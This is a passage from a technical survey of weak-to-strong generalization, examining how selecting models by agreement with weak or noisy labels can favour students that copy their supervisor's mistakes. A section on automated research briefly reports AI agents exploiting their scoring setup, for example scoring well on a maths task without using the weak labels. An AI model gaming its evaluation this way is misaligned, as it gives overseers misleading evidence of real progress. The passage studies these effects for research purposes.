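Limited data can also keep a student from copying its supervisor, even without early stopping. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study linear regression in which supervisor and student have the same inputs and training rule, and both train until they fit their labels perfectly. If the student trains on fewer weak labels than there are input dimensions, many solutions fit those labels, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest weights. This solution can leave out more of the supervisor's error than of the truth.

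The student loses too much of the truth if it trains on too few labels and inherits its supervisor's error if it trains on too many. It beats its supervisor over one range of label counts, over two separate ranges, or at every count below the number of dimensions, depending on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary. Once there are as many labels as dimensions, the student copies its supervisor exactly. A developer who chose the number of labels by held-out agreement would end up with this copy, since no other student can agree with the supervisor more.

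More labels are not always harmful. When Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student fewer random features than labels, the shortage of features filters what the student learns from the supervisor, and extra labels only reduce estimation noise.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* finds a similar pattern with a neural network as the student. In its artificial data, 30% of items contain only hard signals, which the linear supervisor can't use, so it guesses on them. It gets nearly everything else right, for an accuracy of 85.1%. The student can learn the hard signals from other items that contain both an easy and a hard signal, because the supervisor labels those correctly. The outcome depended on the number of weak labels:

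| Weak labels | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student memorised the labels and stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy |
| 2,000 | The student ended above the supervisor's accuracy without early stopping |
| 20,000 | The student became almost perfect early on, then got worse |

The late decline may occur because correctly labelled items stop affecting the student once it fits them well. The wrongly labelled hard items still have large losses, so they dominate the later updates and the student unlearns the hard signals. The paper supports this explanation with simulations but does not prove it.

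A second experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, some of them dimmed almost to black, and the student had to tell odd from even. After 300 epochs, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, but more accurate by 2.4 points with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500, and about 0.7 with 2,000 or 2,500. The rise and fall match the theory, but the evidence is weak because each figure averages only five runs and the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points.

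Held-out agreement would be a poor guide in the artificial data with 20,000 labels. The supervisor is right on half of the hard items, so a student whose answers on those items are unrelated to the supervisor's guesses will match half of them, however many it gets right. An almost perfect student and one that has unlearned the hard signals could therefore both have held-out agreement of about 85%. If the second student had learned to predict even a few of the supervisor's guesses, its agreement would be higher. The paper plots accuracy on the weak training labels and on true test labels, but not held-out agreement, so it is unclear which checkpoint this criterion would have selected.

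## How much accuracy has been lost by selecting on weak labels instead of true ones?

Measuring this loss directly requires selecting from the same candidate models twice, once with weak labels and once with true ones, and comparing the accuracy of the two selected models. Few experiments do exactly this. Some that come close found almost no loss, but in one, selecting on weak labels lost nearly all the accuracy the students could have gained over their supervisor.

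### Smaller models and hand-written rules

On their yes-or-no language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared the final model with checkpoints chosen by weak labels and by true labels. Choosing by true labels raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over the final model and by 10 points over choosing by weak labels. Weak labels therefore gave about a third of the possible improvement, though the figures compare medians over all tasks and pairs of models, so the subtraction is only approximate. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, choosing by true labels gave a PGR 15 points higher than choosing by weak labels, or about 5 points higher if training included the confidence loss.

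These PGR losses are smaller when converted to accuracy. If the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the ceiling is 90%, losing 10 points of PGR means losing 2 points of accuracy. The losses are still large compared with what the students gained. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 25% of the gap.

The losses may also be somewhat exaggerated. The "best" checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy on the same test items used to score it, so its score benefits from luck. Burns and colleagues say that this may slightly overstate the best accuracies. If two equally good checkpoints differ in correctness on 5% of 1,000 test items, chance alone will typically separate their scores by about 0.7 points of accuracy. That is 3.5 points of PGR when the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points apart. A fairer test would choose the checkpoint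 on one set of true labels and score it on another.

For reward modelling, stopping on true labels typically gave a PGR about 5 points higher than the final model's. The team did not try stopping on weak labels there, but it probably wouldn't have helped much. These students lost accuracy without memorising items, so their agreement with the weak labels probably kept rising until training ended. Selecting on weak labels would then have kept a model close to the final one and missed most of the 5 points. Another 5 points would have been a considerable improvement, since the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

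Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found a larger loss when the supervisor was a set of hand-written rules. They used eight English datasets, each with its own rules, for tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text. One rule for film reviews, for example, votes "negative" if the review contains "than this" or "than the film". The weak label is the majority vote among the rules. On the six classification tasks, between 55% and 81% of these labels are right.

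The students were copies of RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. Zhu and colleagues trained them with five methods, namely plain fine-tuning and four more elaborate methods for noisy labels. They then chose the hyperparameters and the stopping point in one of three ways:

- with a clean validation set
- with the same held-out items, labelled by the rules
- with no validation data, using five sets of hyperparameters drawn at random

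All five methods produced models that were more accurate than the rules when selected on true labels, but only barely so when selected on weak labels. The models selected on weak labels also did no better than models with random settings, though this comparison covers only three of the methods because the other two can't run without validation data.

Zhu and colleagues plot these gains without listing them, but a replication by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, allows a rough estimate. They fine-tuned models on the rules' labels and used 50 true labels per class to decide when to stop. The table compares the results with the accuracy of the rules that Zhu and colleagues report:

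| Dataset | Rules | Model stopped with true labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (business reviews) | 73.3% | 86.8% | 13.5 points |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 73.9% | 84.6% | 10.7 points |
| TREC (types of question) | 62.6% | 67.8% | 5.2 points |
| AG News (news topics) | 81.2% | 85.9% | 4.7 points |
| ChemProt (chemical relations) | 55.1% | 58.3% | 3.2 points |

If models chosen with weak labels barely beat the rules, selecting on weak labels loses most of the accuracy points in the last column, or very roughly 3 to 14. This estimate combines two studies, and the results varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points on TREC.

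*Stronger Than You Think* mainly disputes a different claim by Zhu and colleagues, that weak labels are hardly worth having because a model trained directly on a few dozen true labels per class usually does as well. Zhang and colleagues reply that the usual test datasets are too easy. On a banking dataset with 77 classes, training on weak labels and then on about 60 true ones gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 23.6% from the true labels alone. On that dataset and a set of product reviews, a developer would need more than 1,000 true labels to do without the weak ones. But whenever Zhang and colleagues trained on weak labels, they used true labels to decide when to stop. Their results show that weak labels can be valuable for training, but don't contradict the finding about selection. They also don't show how much of the advantage on the banking data would remain if the developer had to use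 weak labels to decide when to stop.

Zhu and colleagues' training curves suggest why the rules' labels were so poor for choosing models. Early in training, a well-pretrained student predicted the true labels better than the rules' labels, but its predictions moved towards the rules' labels as training continued. A good stopping point for these students therefore came earlier than the one that held-out agreement with the rules would select. Students pretrained on far less text fitted the weak labels first and had difficulty exceeding their accuracy at any point.

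In most cases, a handful of true labels per class was enough to select a model that outperformed the rules. The benefit levelled off at about 30 labels per class, or about 200 sentences for name-finding tasks. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers should train on these labels instead of using them for selection. On most of the classification tasks, models trained on just 10 to 20 true labels per class matched or beat one of the best methods for weak labels, which used the same true labels only for selection.

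### Crowds and artificial errors

The results are more favourable when many people supply the labels. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 35 datasets with labels from real people, mostly paid crowdworkers. The datasets are seven versions each of five collections (one of songs, two of pictures, one of news articles and one of film reviews). One version keeps all the labels. The others keep one, two or a varying number of labels per item, chosen at random or by keeping wrong labels first. Depending on the version, 20 to 203 people contributed labels, and their majority vote is wrong on 11% to 87% of items.

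For each method, the researchers tried 50 sets of hyperparameters. They scored each set by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth until every fifth had been tested on. They then retrained the model five times on all the data with the chosen hyperparameters and measured its accuracy on true labels.

Their simplest criterion is held-out agreement with the majority vote. Others rely on the fact that most of these methods train two models, one that predicts the true class and one that predicts each worker's answers. These criteria score the second model against the workers' actual answers, so a candidate gets credit for predicting a worker's mistakes even if its own predictions of the true class don't repeat them. Ordinary held-out agreement gives no such credit. Another criterion ranks the candidates by several of these scores and averages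 the ranks.

Selection with true labels was the most reliable overall, but Herde and colleagues describe its lead over the noisy criteria as relatively small. They recommend the average of ranks as a robust choice. Plain agreement with the majority vote did worse but still clearly improved on default settings.

These conclusions come from rankings of the criteria, and a better rank can mean a large gain in accuracy or a tiny one. Herde and colleagues also average over all 35 datasets, without separating high noise from low or one label per item from several. The accuracies on the noisiest version of the song data, where 87% of the labels are wrong, show how irregular single results can be:

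| Training method | Chosen with true labels | Chosen by majority-vote agreement | Chosen by average rank | Default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 20.3% | not applicable | 18.5% |
| Crowd-layer | 25.7% | 19.5% | 25.7% | 20.3% |
| Coin-net | 16.4% | 19.8% | 24.6% | 16.5% |

Selecting on true labels gave the worst model in the last row. This can happen because cross-validation trains on only part of the data, and the best settings for four fifths of the songs may not be the best for all of them. The test set also has only 300 songs, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better. A model trained on true labels reached 79.7%, so in this extreme case bad training labels lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, far more than any choice among the candidates could recover.

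Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, studied choosing the training epoch rather than hyperparameters. They trained models to sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes, with about 90,000 images for training and 10,000 held out. They added errors to the labels in two ways. Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes. For what they call instance-dependent noise, they took the errors from a classifier trained on true labels, so a mislabeled image is most likely to get the label of the wrong class it most resembles.

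For every run, they report the highest test accuracy at any epoch, the test accuracy at the epoch that agreed best with the noisy held-out labels, and the average over the last few epochs. With ordinary training, the results were:

| Noise | Best epoch | Epoch chosen with noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
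| Symmetric, 90% | 13.4% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| Instance-dependent, 20% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| Instance-dependent, 50% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Instance-dependent, 90% | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The fourth row must contain a small error, since no epoch can be more accurate than the best one. At 50% symmetric noise, selecting with noisy labels gave accuracy 41 points above that of the last epochs and less than 1 point below the best.

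Ma and colleagues also tested ten methods designed to resist label noise, and several of them lost more than ordinary training did. Across all eleven methods, the chosen epoch fell short of the best by the following amounts:

| Noise | Median loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 50% | 1.2 points | 0.2 to 6.1 |
| Instance-dependent, 50% | 2.7 points | 0 to 10.7 |
| Symmetric, 90% | 7.2 points | 0 to 22.3 |
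| Instance-dependent, 90% | 11.0 points | 4.4 to 15.0 |

Losses of this size can change which method looks better. At 50% instance-dependent noise, the JoCoR method beats ordinary training by 81.3% to 76.6% at the best epoch, but loses by 71.1% to 76.3% at the epoch a developer would choose.

The best epoch is again the one that scores highest on the test set. Ma and colleagues didn't select with true held-out labels, so the gaps include any accuracy that a developer selecting with true labels would also have lost. Each figure averages three runs.

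The results differ between 50% and 90% noise because of how the researchers made the errors. Their instance-dependent noise is milder than its name suggests, because the image affects which wrong label it can get, but its chance of getting one is drawn at random. At 50% noise, an image keeps its right label about half the time, and the wrong classes share the other half. The right label is therefore still the most likely one, though only by a little if one wrong class takes nearly all of the rest. At 90% noise, some wrong label is almost always more likely than the right one, so the predictor that agrees most with the labels is wrong on nearly every image. For seven of the eleven methods, selecting an epoch with the 90%-noise labels was worse than keeping the last epochs.

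Symmetric noise at 90% also exceeds the limit for random errors, which is 8/9 (88.9%) for nine classes. By the benchmark's formula, an image gets its right label with 10% probability and each wrong label with 11.25%, so more accurate models agree slightly less with the labels. The selected models were right on 7.8% of images on average, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

### Labels from the candidates themselves

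A developer with many finished models and no labels could also take labels from the models' own predictions. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, built a "noisy oracle" that does this. It labels each item with the models' most common prediction when a task has few classes, and when there are many, it draws a class at random in proportion to the number of models that predicted it. Their experiments cover more than 1,500 models in 18 collections.

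They warn that these labels alone may not reliably identify the best model, or even one close to it. The vote favours the most typical candidate. Suppose three models classify an item, and two of them, fine-tuned from the same base model, make the same mistake while the third is correct. The vote adopts the wrong answer, so the two wrong models are scored as correct and the third as wrong. The problem is worse when the collection contains many near-copies of a mediocre model.

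Okanovic and colleagues intended the oracle for setting one parameter of a method that decides which items people should label, not for choosing the model. The values they set with it were within 0.01 of those they got from true labels. So labels that rank the candidates badly can still contain useful information about how much the candidates disagree.

### Why the results differ

The loss in accuracy probably depends most on the kind of error in the weak labels. Small language models and keyword rules make mistakes that a student can learn. In the tissue images, the mislabeled items were chosen at random, so at 20% or 50% noise there was no pattern of mistakes to learn.

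Crowd labels fall in between. On the film reviews in *crowd-hpo*, a single worker's label is wrong about 21% of the time, and a majority vote over five or six labels is wrong 11% of the time. If the workers erred independently and equally often, a vote among five would be wrong only about 6.5% of the time. But the workers share some mistakes, and those remain in the held-out labels after voting. Voting can't reduce the errors when the supervisor is a single fixed model. Labels from keyword rules can also be combined by vote, but on Zhu and colleagues' datasets many items match only one or two rules, so there are often few labels to combine.

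The range of candidates also matters. Herde and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, a thousandfold range, and between 5 and 50 epochs. Some of those settings must produce very poor models, and held-out agreement is good at rejecting these because they get many items wrong that the crowd gets right. For plain fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues tried only nine combinations, and the highest learning rate was 2.5 times the lowest. All nine are sensible settings, so the candidates probably differed less in how well they had learned the task and more in how closely they imitated the rules. When candidates differ in how closely they imitate the rules, agreement tends to favour the worse model.

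The studies also use different standards of success. Herde and colleagues call a criterion effective if it improves on default settings. Weak labels met a similar standard in Burns and colleagues' study, where early stopping on them gave about 5 points more PGR than no early stopping. Zhu and colleagues ask whether the chosen model beats its own supervisor, which is a harder standard to meet. A developer could accept all three results and conclude that selecting on weak labels is usually better than not selecting, except when the candidates are already reasonable and the supervisor's mistakes are easy to learn.

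This explanation is an interpretation and could be wrong, because no experiment here changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The studies also differ in other ways that might matter. For example, Herde and colleagues trained only small networks, which for pictures and film reviews sat on top of frozen pretrained models, while Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models.

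### Does a loss of accuracy mean more imitation?

These experiments measure accuracy, and it is tempting to read every loss as a sign that the developer chose a better imitator. On yes-or-no tasks, this is partly justified. Compare the candidate with the highest agreement with the most accurate one. Let g be the number of correct overrides it lacks, and h the number of extra harmful overrides it makes, both as shares of all items. By the earlier formulas, the accuracy lost is g + h and the agreement gained is g − h, so

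g = (accuracy lost + agreement gained) / 2

The developer chose the candidate with the highest agreement, so the agreement gained can't be negative, and g is at least half of the accuracy lost. Therefore, whenever selecting on weak labels loses accuracy on a yes-or-no task, the chosen model repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes than the most accurate candidate does.

On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, a loss of 10 points of PGR over a 20-point gap is a loss of 2 points of accuracy. The chosen checkpoint would then repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least an additional 1% of items. If the supervisor is wrong on 30% of items, that is at least one in thirty of its mistakes. The share could be much higher, depending on how much agreement rose.

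The inequality holds only if accuracy and agreement are measured on the same items, or on sets so large that chance doesn't matter. With a small held-out set, a checkpoint can have the highest agreement by luck, yet match the supervisor no better than other checkpoints on new items. The inequality can also fail when there are more than two possible answers, because a candidate can then gain agreement by changing which wrong answer it gives. It therefore isn't guaranteed to hold for the tissue images or the song data.

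A chosen model that repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes need not have learned them from the supervisor. The noisy oracle's candidates, for example, finished training before the vote existed, so none of them can have learned to imitate it. But the candidates make similar mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data or because the items are hard, so selecting by agreement with the vote can still pick a worse model.

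The evidence for learned imitation comes from other measurements in the same studies. Zhu and colleagues found that students' predictions moved closer to the rules' labels as training went on. Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss made students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes and reduced the advantage of true-label stopping from 15 points to 5. This fits the view that imitation causes much of the loss, although the confidence loss also changes other things about training. But Burns and colleagues counted repeated mistakes in students trained without early stopping, not in the checkpoints that the two criteria chose. Counting correct and harmful overrides separately for those two checkpoints would show how much more the one chosen with weak labels imitates. Researchers would also need a comparison student of similar accuracy, trained without the supervisor's labels,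 to distinguish mistakes learned from the supervisor from mistakes both models make because the examples are hard.

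## Which training methods and model sizes does the criterion favour?

A developer has to choose a training method and a student size as well as a stopping point. The rule for ranking two checkpoints also applies to any two finished models. On yes-or-no tasks, held-out agreement ranks them correctly only if they differ more in harmful overrides than in correct ones. A method that works by getting the student to correct its supervisor is likely to violate this condition. The best-known example is the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues.

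### The confidence loss

Plain training penalises the student only for departing from the weak label. The confidence loss also penalises it for departing from its own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to training on a single blended label:

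target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer

Take a sarcastic complaint to which the supervisor gives a 0.2 probability of being a complaint, while the student currently gives it 0.6. If the student's answer rounds to 1, the targets are:

| α | Target | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Moves towards the supervisor's mistake |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | Moves towards the mistake, but less far |
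| 0.50 | 0.60 | Stays where it is |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | Becomes more confident of the right answer |

When the student's predictions are rounded at 50%, an α above 0.5 makes the target favour the student's answer, however confident the supervisor is. This holds even when the student is wrong and the supervisor is right, so the method depends on the student's early answers being mostly correct. Burns and colleagues therefore started α at zero and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which stops the student from reinforcing the same answer for every example. This balancing is practical only for tasks with few classes.

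With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and on some datasets it made little difference or made results worse.

### How agreement would rank the confidence loss

The confidence loss also considerably lowered agreement between student and supervisor, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the cases where the loss worked best, agreement fell below the student's accuracy.

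To see how selection would treat such a student, suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the ceiling is 90%. A PGR of 25% then means 75% accuracy, and a PGR of 80% means 86%. Suppose also that both students make harmful overrides on 5% of items (an invented figure), so that the whole difference comes from correct ones:

| Training | Correct overrides | Harmful overrides | Accuracy | Agreement |
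|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 5% | 75% | 85% |
| With the confidence loss | 21% | 5% | 86% | 74% |

The confidence loss raises accuracy by 11 points but lowers agreement by 11 points, so a developer who selected by agreement would keep the student trained without it. Tuning α by agreement would favour values that are too low for the same reason. This is an inference from the measured fall in agreement, because Burns and colleagues did not choose α this way. They tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, with true labels available.

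The criterion can sometimes favour a confidence loss. If plain training mostly memorises individual wrong labels, a confidence term could reduce the memorisation and raise held-out agreement. If the supervisor's errors are random, agreement and accuracy rise together, so the criterion would favour the confidence loss whenever it improved accuracy. Selecting by agreement works against the confidence loss when the supervisor's mistakes are learnable, which is also when a student most needs help to avoid copying them.

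Lower agreement alone doesn't show that a method works. Burns and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weak labels. The students then reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but they did not end up more accurate.

### Results for the same loss elsewhere

Later experiments found smaller and less consistent benefits. In EleutherAI's replication, the confidence loss with α = 0.5 beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time. However, two tests that account for the size of each difference gave only weak evidence of a typical benefit (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079), which suggests that some of the five losses were large compared with the gains.

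The experiment can't show whether stopping on weak labels reduced the benefit, and Burns and colleagues also stopped on weak labels when they found the large gain. EleutherAI instead suggests model size as the explanation. Its supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and its student had 8 billion, and Burns and colleagues saw little effect with a similar gap.

In their experiments on selective training, Lang and colleagues compared plain training with the confidence loss on three datasets. The student was Qwen-14B and the supervisors were GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B, all now old models.

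| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Plain training | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the confidence loss made the student perform worse than its supervisor when the supervisor was GPT-2, but helped when the supervisor was Qwen-1.8B. A developer therefore needs a way to decide case by case whether to use the method. A criterion that always preferred plain training would avoid the 3.7-point loss in the second row but give up gains of 1.4 to 4.3 points in four of the other rows. In tests with GPT-2 models, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in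 Theory and Practice* found a slight improvement with a cautious α of 0.2.

### Methods that change the labels

Some methods replace the supervisor partway through, so it is unclear whose labels a candidate should agree with. In bootstrapping, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a still larger one. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. Bootstrapping recovered more of the gap than training the final student directly, especially for the largest students. In early tests it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

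If the developer scores the final bootstrapped student against its immediate supervisor, the score measures only how closely the student copied that supervisor. It isn't comparable with the agreement score of a directly trained student, whose labels came from a different model. Scoring both students against the original supervisor would make the scores comparable, but would penalise every correction that the intermediate models made and passed on. Burns and colleagues give no agreement figures for the bootstrapped students.

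EleutherAI tried a related method in which the trained student relabels its own training data and a fresh copy learns from the new labels. Two rounds did not consistently improve performance. The fresh copy might still agree closely with the new labels, since a model of the same kind produced them.

### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger plainly trained students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did. Agreement fell with size on language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and the drop was especially large on items the supervisor got wrong. The same trend appeared when they measured cross-entropy instead of agreement. They had not expected this, because larger models have more capacity to learn a supervisor's mistakes.

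Larger students were also generally more accurate on the language tasks, so held-out agreement would tend to rank students of different sizes in reverse order of accuracy. In chess, however, larger students recovered less of the gap for a given supervisor, and with the smallest supervisors, accuracy hardly changed with student size. Choosing a small student there might reduce accuracy only slightly. Because chess offers many possible moves, agreement can also fall without any improvement in accuracy.

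Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. But on a yes-or-no question, a student that doesn't repeat one of its supervisor's mistakes has answered correctly, so a student that knows more will repeat fewer mistakes even if it is just as good at imitation.

Few developers would choose a smaller model only because it agreed more with the supervisor, since other tests usually show that the larger one is more capable. The bias is harder to notice when the candidates are the same size and come from different developers.

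### Image models that copied more as they improved

More capable models repeated more labelling errors in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers checked each flagged item, except in the largest sets, where they checked only a sample. The team then compared 34 existing image models on 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which most workers chose a label other than the official one.

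| Model | Repeated the wrong official label | Gave the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| Xception | 17.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch version) | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% |

On these pictures, the large NASNet model ranked first by the official labels and 29th by the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

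The ranking of the models over the whole test set hardly changed, because the corrected pictures made up only 2.9% of the items counted. NASNet's 13-point lead in repeating wrong labels raises its overall agreement by less than 0.4 points, and its 16-point deficit on the corrected labels lowers its overall accuracy by less than 0.5 points. When Northcutt and colleagues simulated test sets with a larger share of mislabelled pictures, some smaller models overtook larger ones on corrected accuracy, but the larger ones still scored higher on the official labels.

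The comparison is limited to errors that an existing model, ResNet-50, helped to find, because the algorithm used that model's predictions to flag pictures and propose new labels. The results also don't show that smaller is always better, since AlexNet, an early and weak model, came last on the corrected labels. A second test, on CIFAR-10, showed a similar pattern but had only 18 corrected pictures.

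Three differences may explain why size had the opposite effect for Burns and colleagues:

- **Pretraining.** Their students had already learned a great deal from text before they saw a weak label. Most of what the ImageNet models knew about the classes came from labels with the same kinds of errors as the test set.
- **Amount of data.** The language students trained on limited data for at most two epochs. ImageNet has more than a million training pictures, and models usually go through them many times.
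- **Source of the errors.** A small language model made the mistakes in the first case. In the second, they came from image searches and human labellers, and may follow patterns that a large image model learns more easily.

None of these studies varied the three separately, so their relative importance is unknown. A larger model has more knowledge that could override wrong labels, but also more capacity to learn the pattern behind them. The human simulator is the extreme case of learning that pattern.

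Another possible cause, according to Northcutt and colleagues, is that researchers developed newer image models by keeping the designs that scored well on the official labels. In that case, a whole field would have been selecting models by agreement with imperfect labels for several years. The study could not separate this from errors the models learned in training, or from greater sensitivity to the change in labels.

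### Two methods in the wrong order

*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) includes a comparison in which selecting by noisy labels favours the worse training method. The paper is mainly about medical images, but this comparison uses small everyday photographs in ten classes. The researchers corrupted 40% of both the training and validation labels, with errors that depended on the picture.

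One classifier learned first from the pictures without labels (self-supervised pretraining) and then from the noisy labels. The other used co-teaching, a noise-resistant training method.

| Method | Accuracy on noisy labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining | 46.5% | 65.8% |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% |

The self-supervised classifier's lead of 0.6 points on noisy labels is small and might be due to chance. The disappearance of co-teaching's 4.1-point lead is more informative. The formula for random errors, which assumes that errors are independent of the pictures and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, predicts agreement of 41.0% for the self-supervised classifier and 43.3% for co-teaching. Their actual agreement was higher by 5.5 and 2.6 points, respectively. The self-supervised classifier therefore matched more of the wrong labels than its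 accuracy alone would explain, enough to put it first.

In another test by Bernhardt and colleagues, with 30% noise in the training labels, co-teaching did worse than the self-supervised classifier, reaching 66.5% on true labels compared with 78.7%. A developer therefore couldn't have avoided the wrong choice by always preferring the same method.

### Agreement between newer language models

Few studies of newer students report how often they repeat their supervisors' mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair with the confidence loss on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. They also trained each student on true labels, which helps distinguish mistakes copied from the supervisor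 from mistakes made because an item is hard.

| Supervisor | Student trained on true labels | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |

The first row covers supervisor mistakes that the student could have corrected. The tasks are yes-or-no, so the student repeated the 28.1% of these mistakes that it did not correct. In the second row, it correctly gave the supervisor's answer 42.2% of the time. The student therefore followed its supervisor more often where the supervisor's answer could improve on its own than where the supervisor was wrong.

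The average accuracies reported by Goel and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of total agreement between supervisor and student. The supervisors were right on 79.2% of items, the students trained on weak labels on 82.5%, and those trained on true labels on 86.3%. The paper also gives a higher ceiling of 89.2% for a student that combined the knowledge of the supervisor and the true-label student. If this is the share of items that at least one of those two gets right, then the supervisor and the weakly trained student agreed on at most about 89% of items. Their agreement was also higher than the supervisor's accuracy, unless the weakly trained student was right on more than 45% of the items that both the supervisor and the true-label student got wrong. Such a high share seems unlikely, so the weakly trained students probably still learned some of their supervisors' mistakes, despite the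 confidence loss.

Students improved more from weak labels when their mistakes before training differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models. A student that starts out similar to its supervisor probably also ends up agreeing with it more. If so, held-out agreement would favour the pairings that tend to improve least.

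Goel and colleagues found a bias of this kind when language models grade other models. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong using only their own knowledge, which is close to checking whether each answer agrees with the judge's own. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than Llama-3.1-70B (41% against 51%) on multiple-choice versions of the questions with a known answer key.

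Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This comparison is between models of about equal ability, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a large student copies little from a much smaller supervisor. But it suggests that a strong student and a strong supervisor may share many mistakes before training starts. Selecting models by agreement would then reward those mistakes, even if the student never learned to imitate the supervisor.

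### When AI agents search for the method

Developers can now automate the choice of method, which makes the score they use more important. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train Qwen3-4B on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and submitted results to a separate server, which calculated a PGR from true labels and returned it to them. In predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23.

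Several of the successful methods reduce the influence of weak labels that conflict with what the student already represents. One (PGR 0.93) uses no labels to look for a direction in the student's activations that separates true from false answers, then gives very little weight to training items where this signal and the weak label disagree. Another (PGR 0.78) estimates how unreliable the supervisor is on each kind of item and replaces the weak labels with corrected probabilities.

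Wen and colleagues don't report agreement, but a student that recovers nearly the whole gap must disagree with its supervisor on nearly as many items as the gap contains, or more. If the agents had been scored on held-out agreement instead of PGR, they would probably have discarded the methods that produce such students and searched for better ways to imitate the supervisor. They were good at exploiting whatever raised their score. On a mathematics task, for example, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak labels.

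A score based on true labels didn't guarantee that a method would work elsewhere either. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers adapted the method that used corrected probabilities to Claude Sonnet 4 and a different set of preferences, the result improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

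## Can the criterion be adjusted so that it stops rewarding imitation?

A developer without true labels could try changing how the score treats disagreement with the supervisor. A successful change would rank the middle checkpoint from the invented training run above the late one. Out of 1,000 held-out items, the middle checkpoint makes 90 more correct overrides and 30 more harmful ones, so it is 6 points more accurate, but its agreement with the supervisor is 12 points lower.

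### Correcting for known error rates

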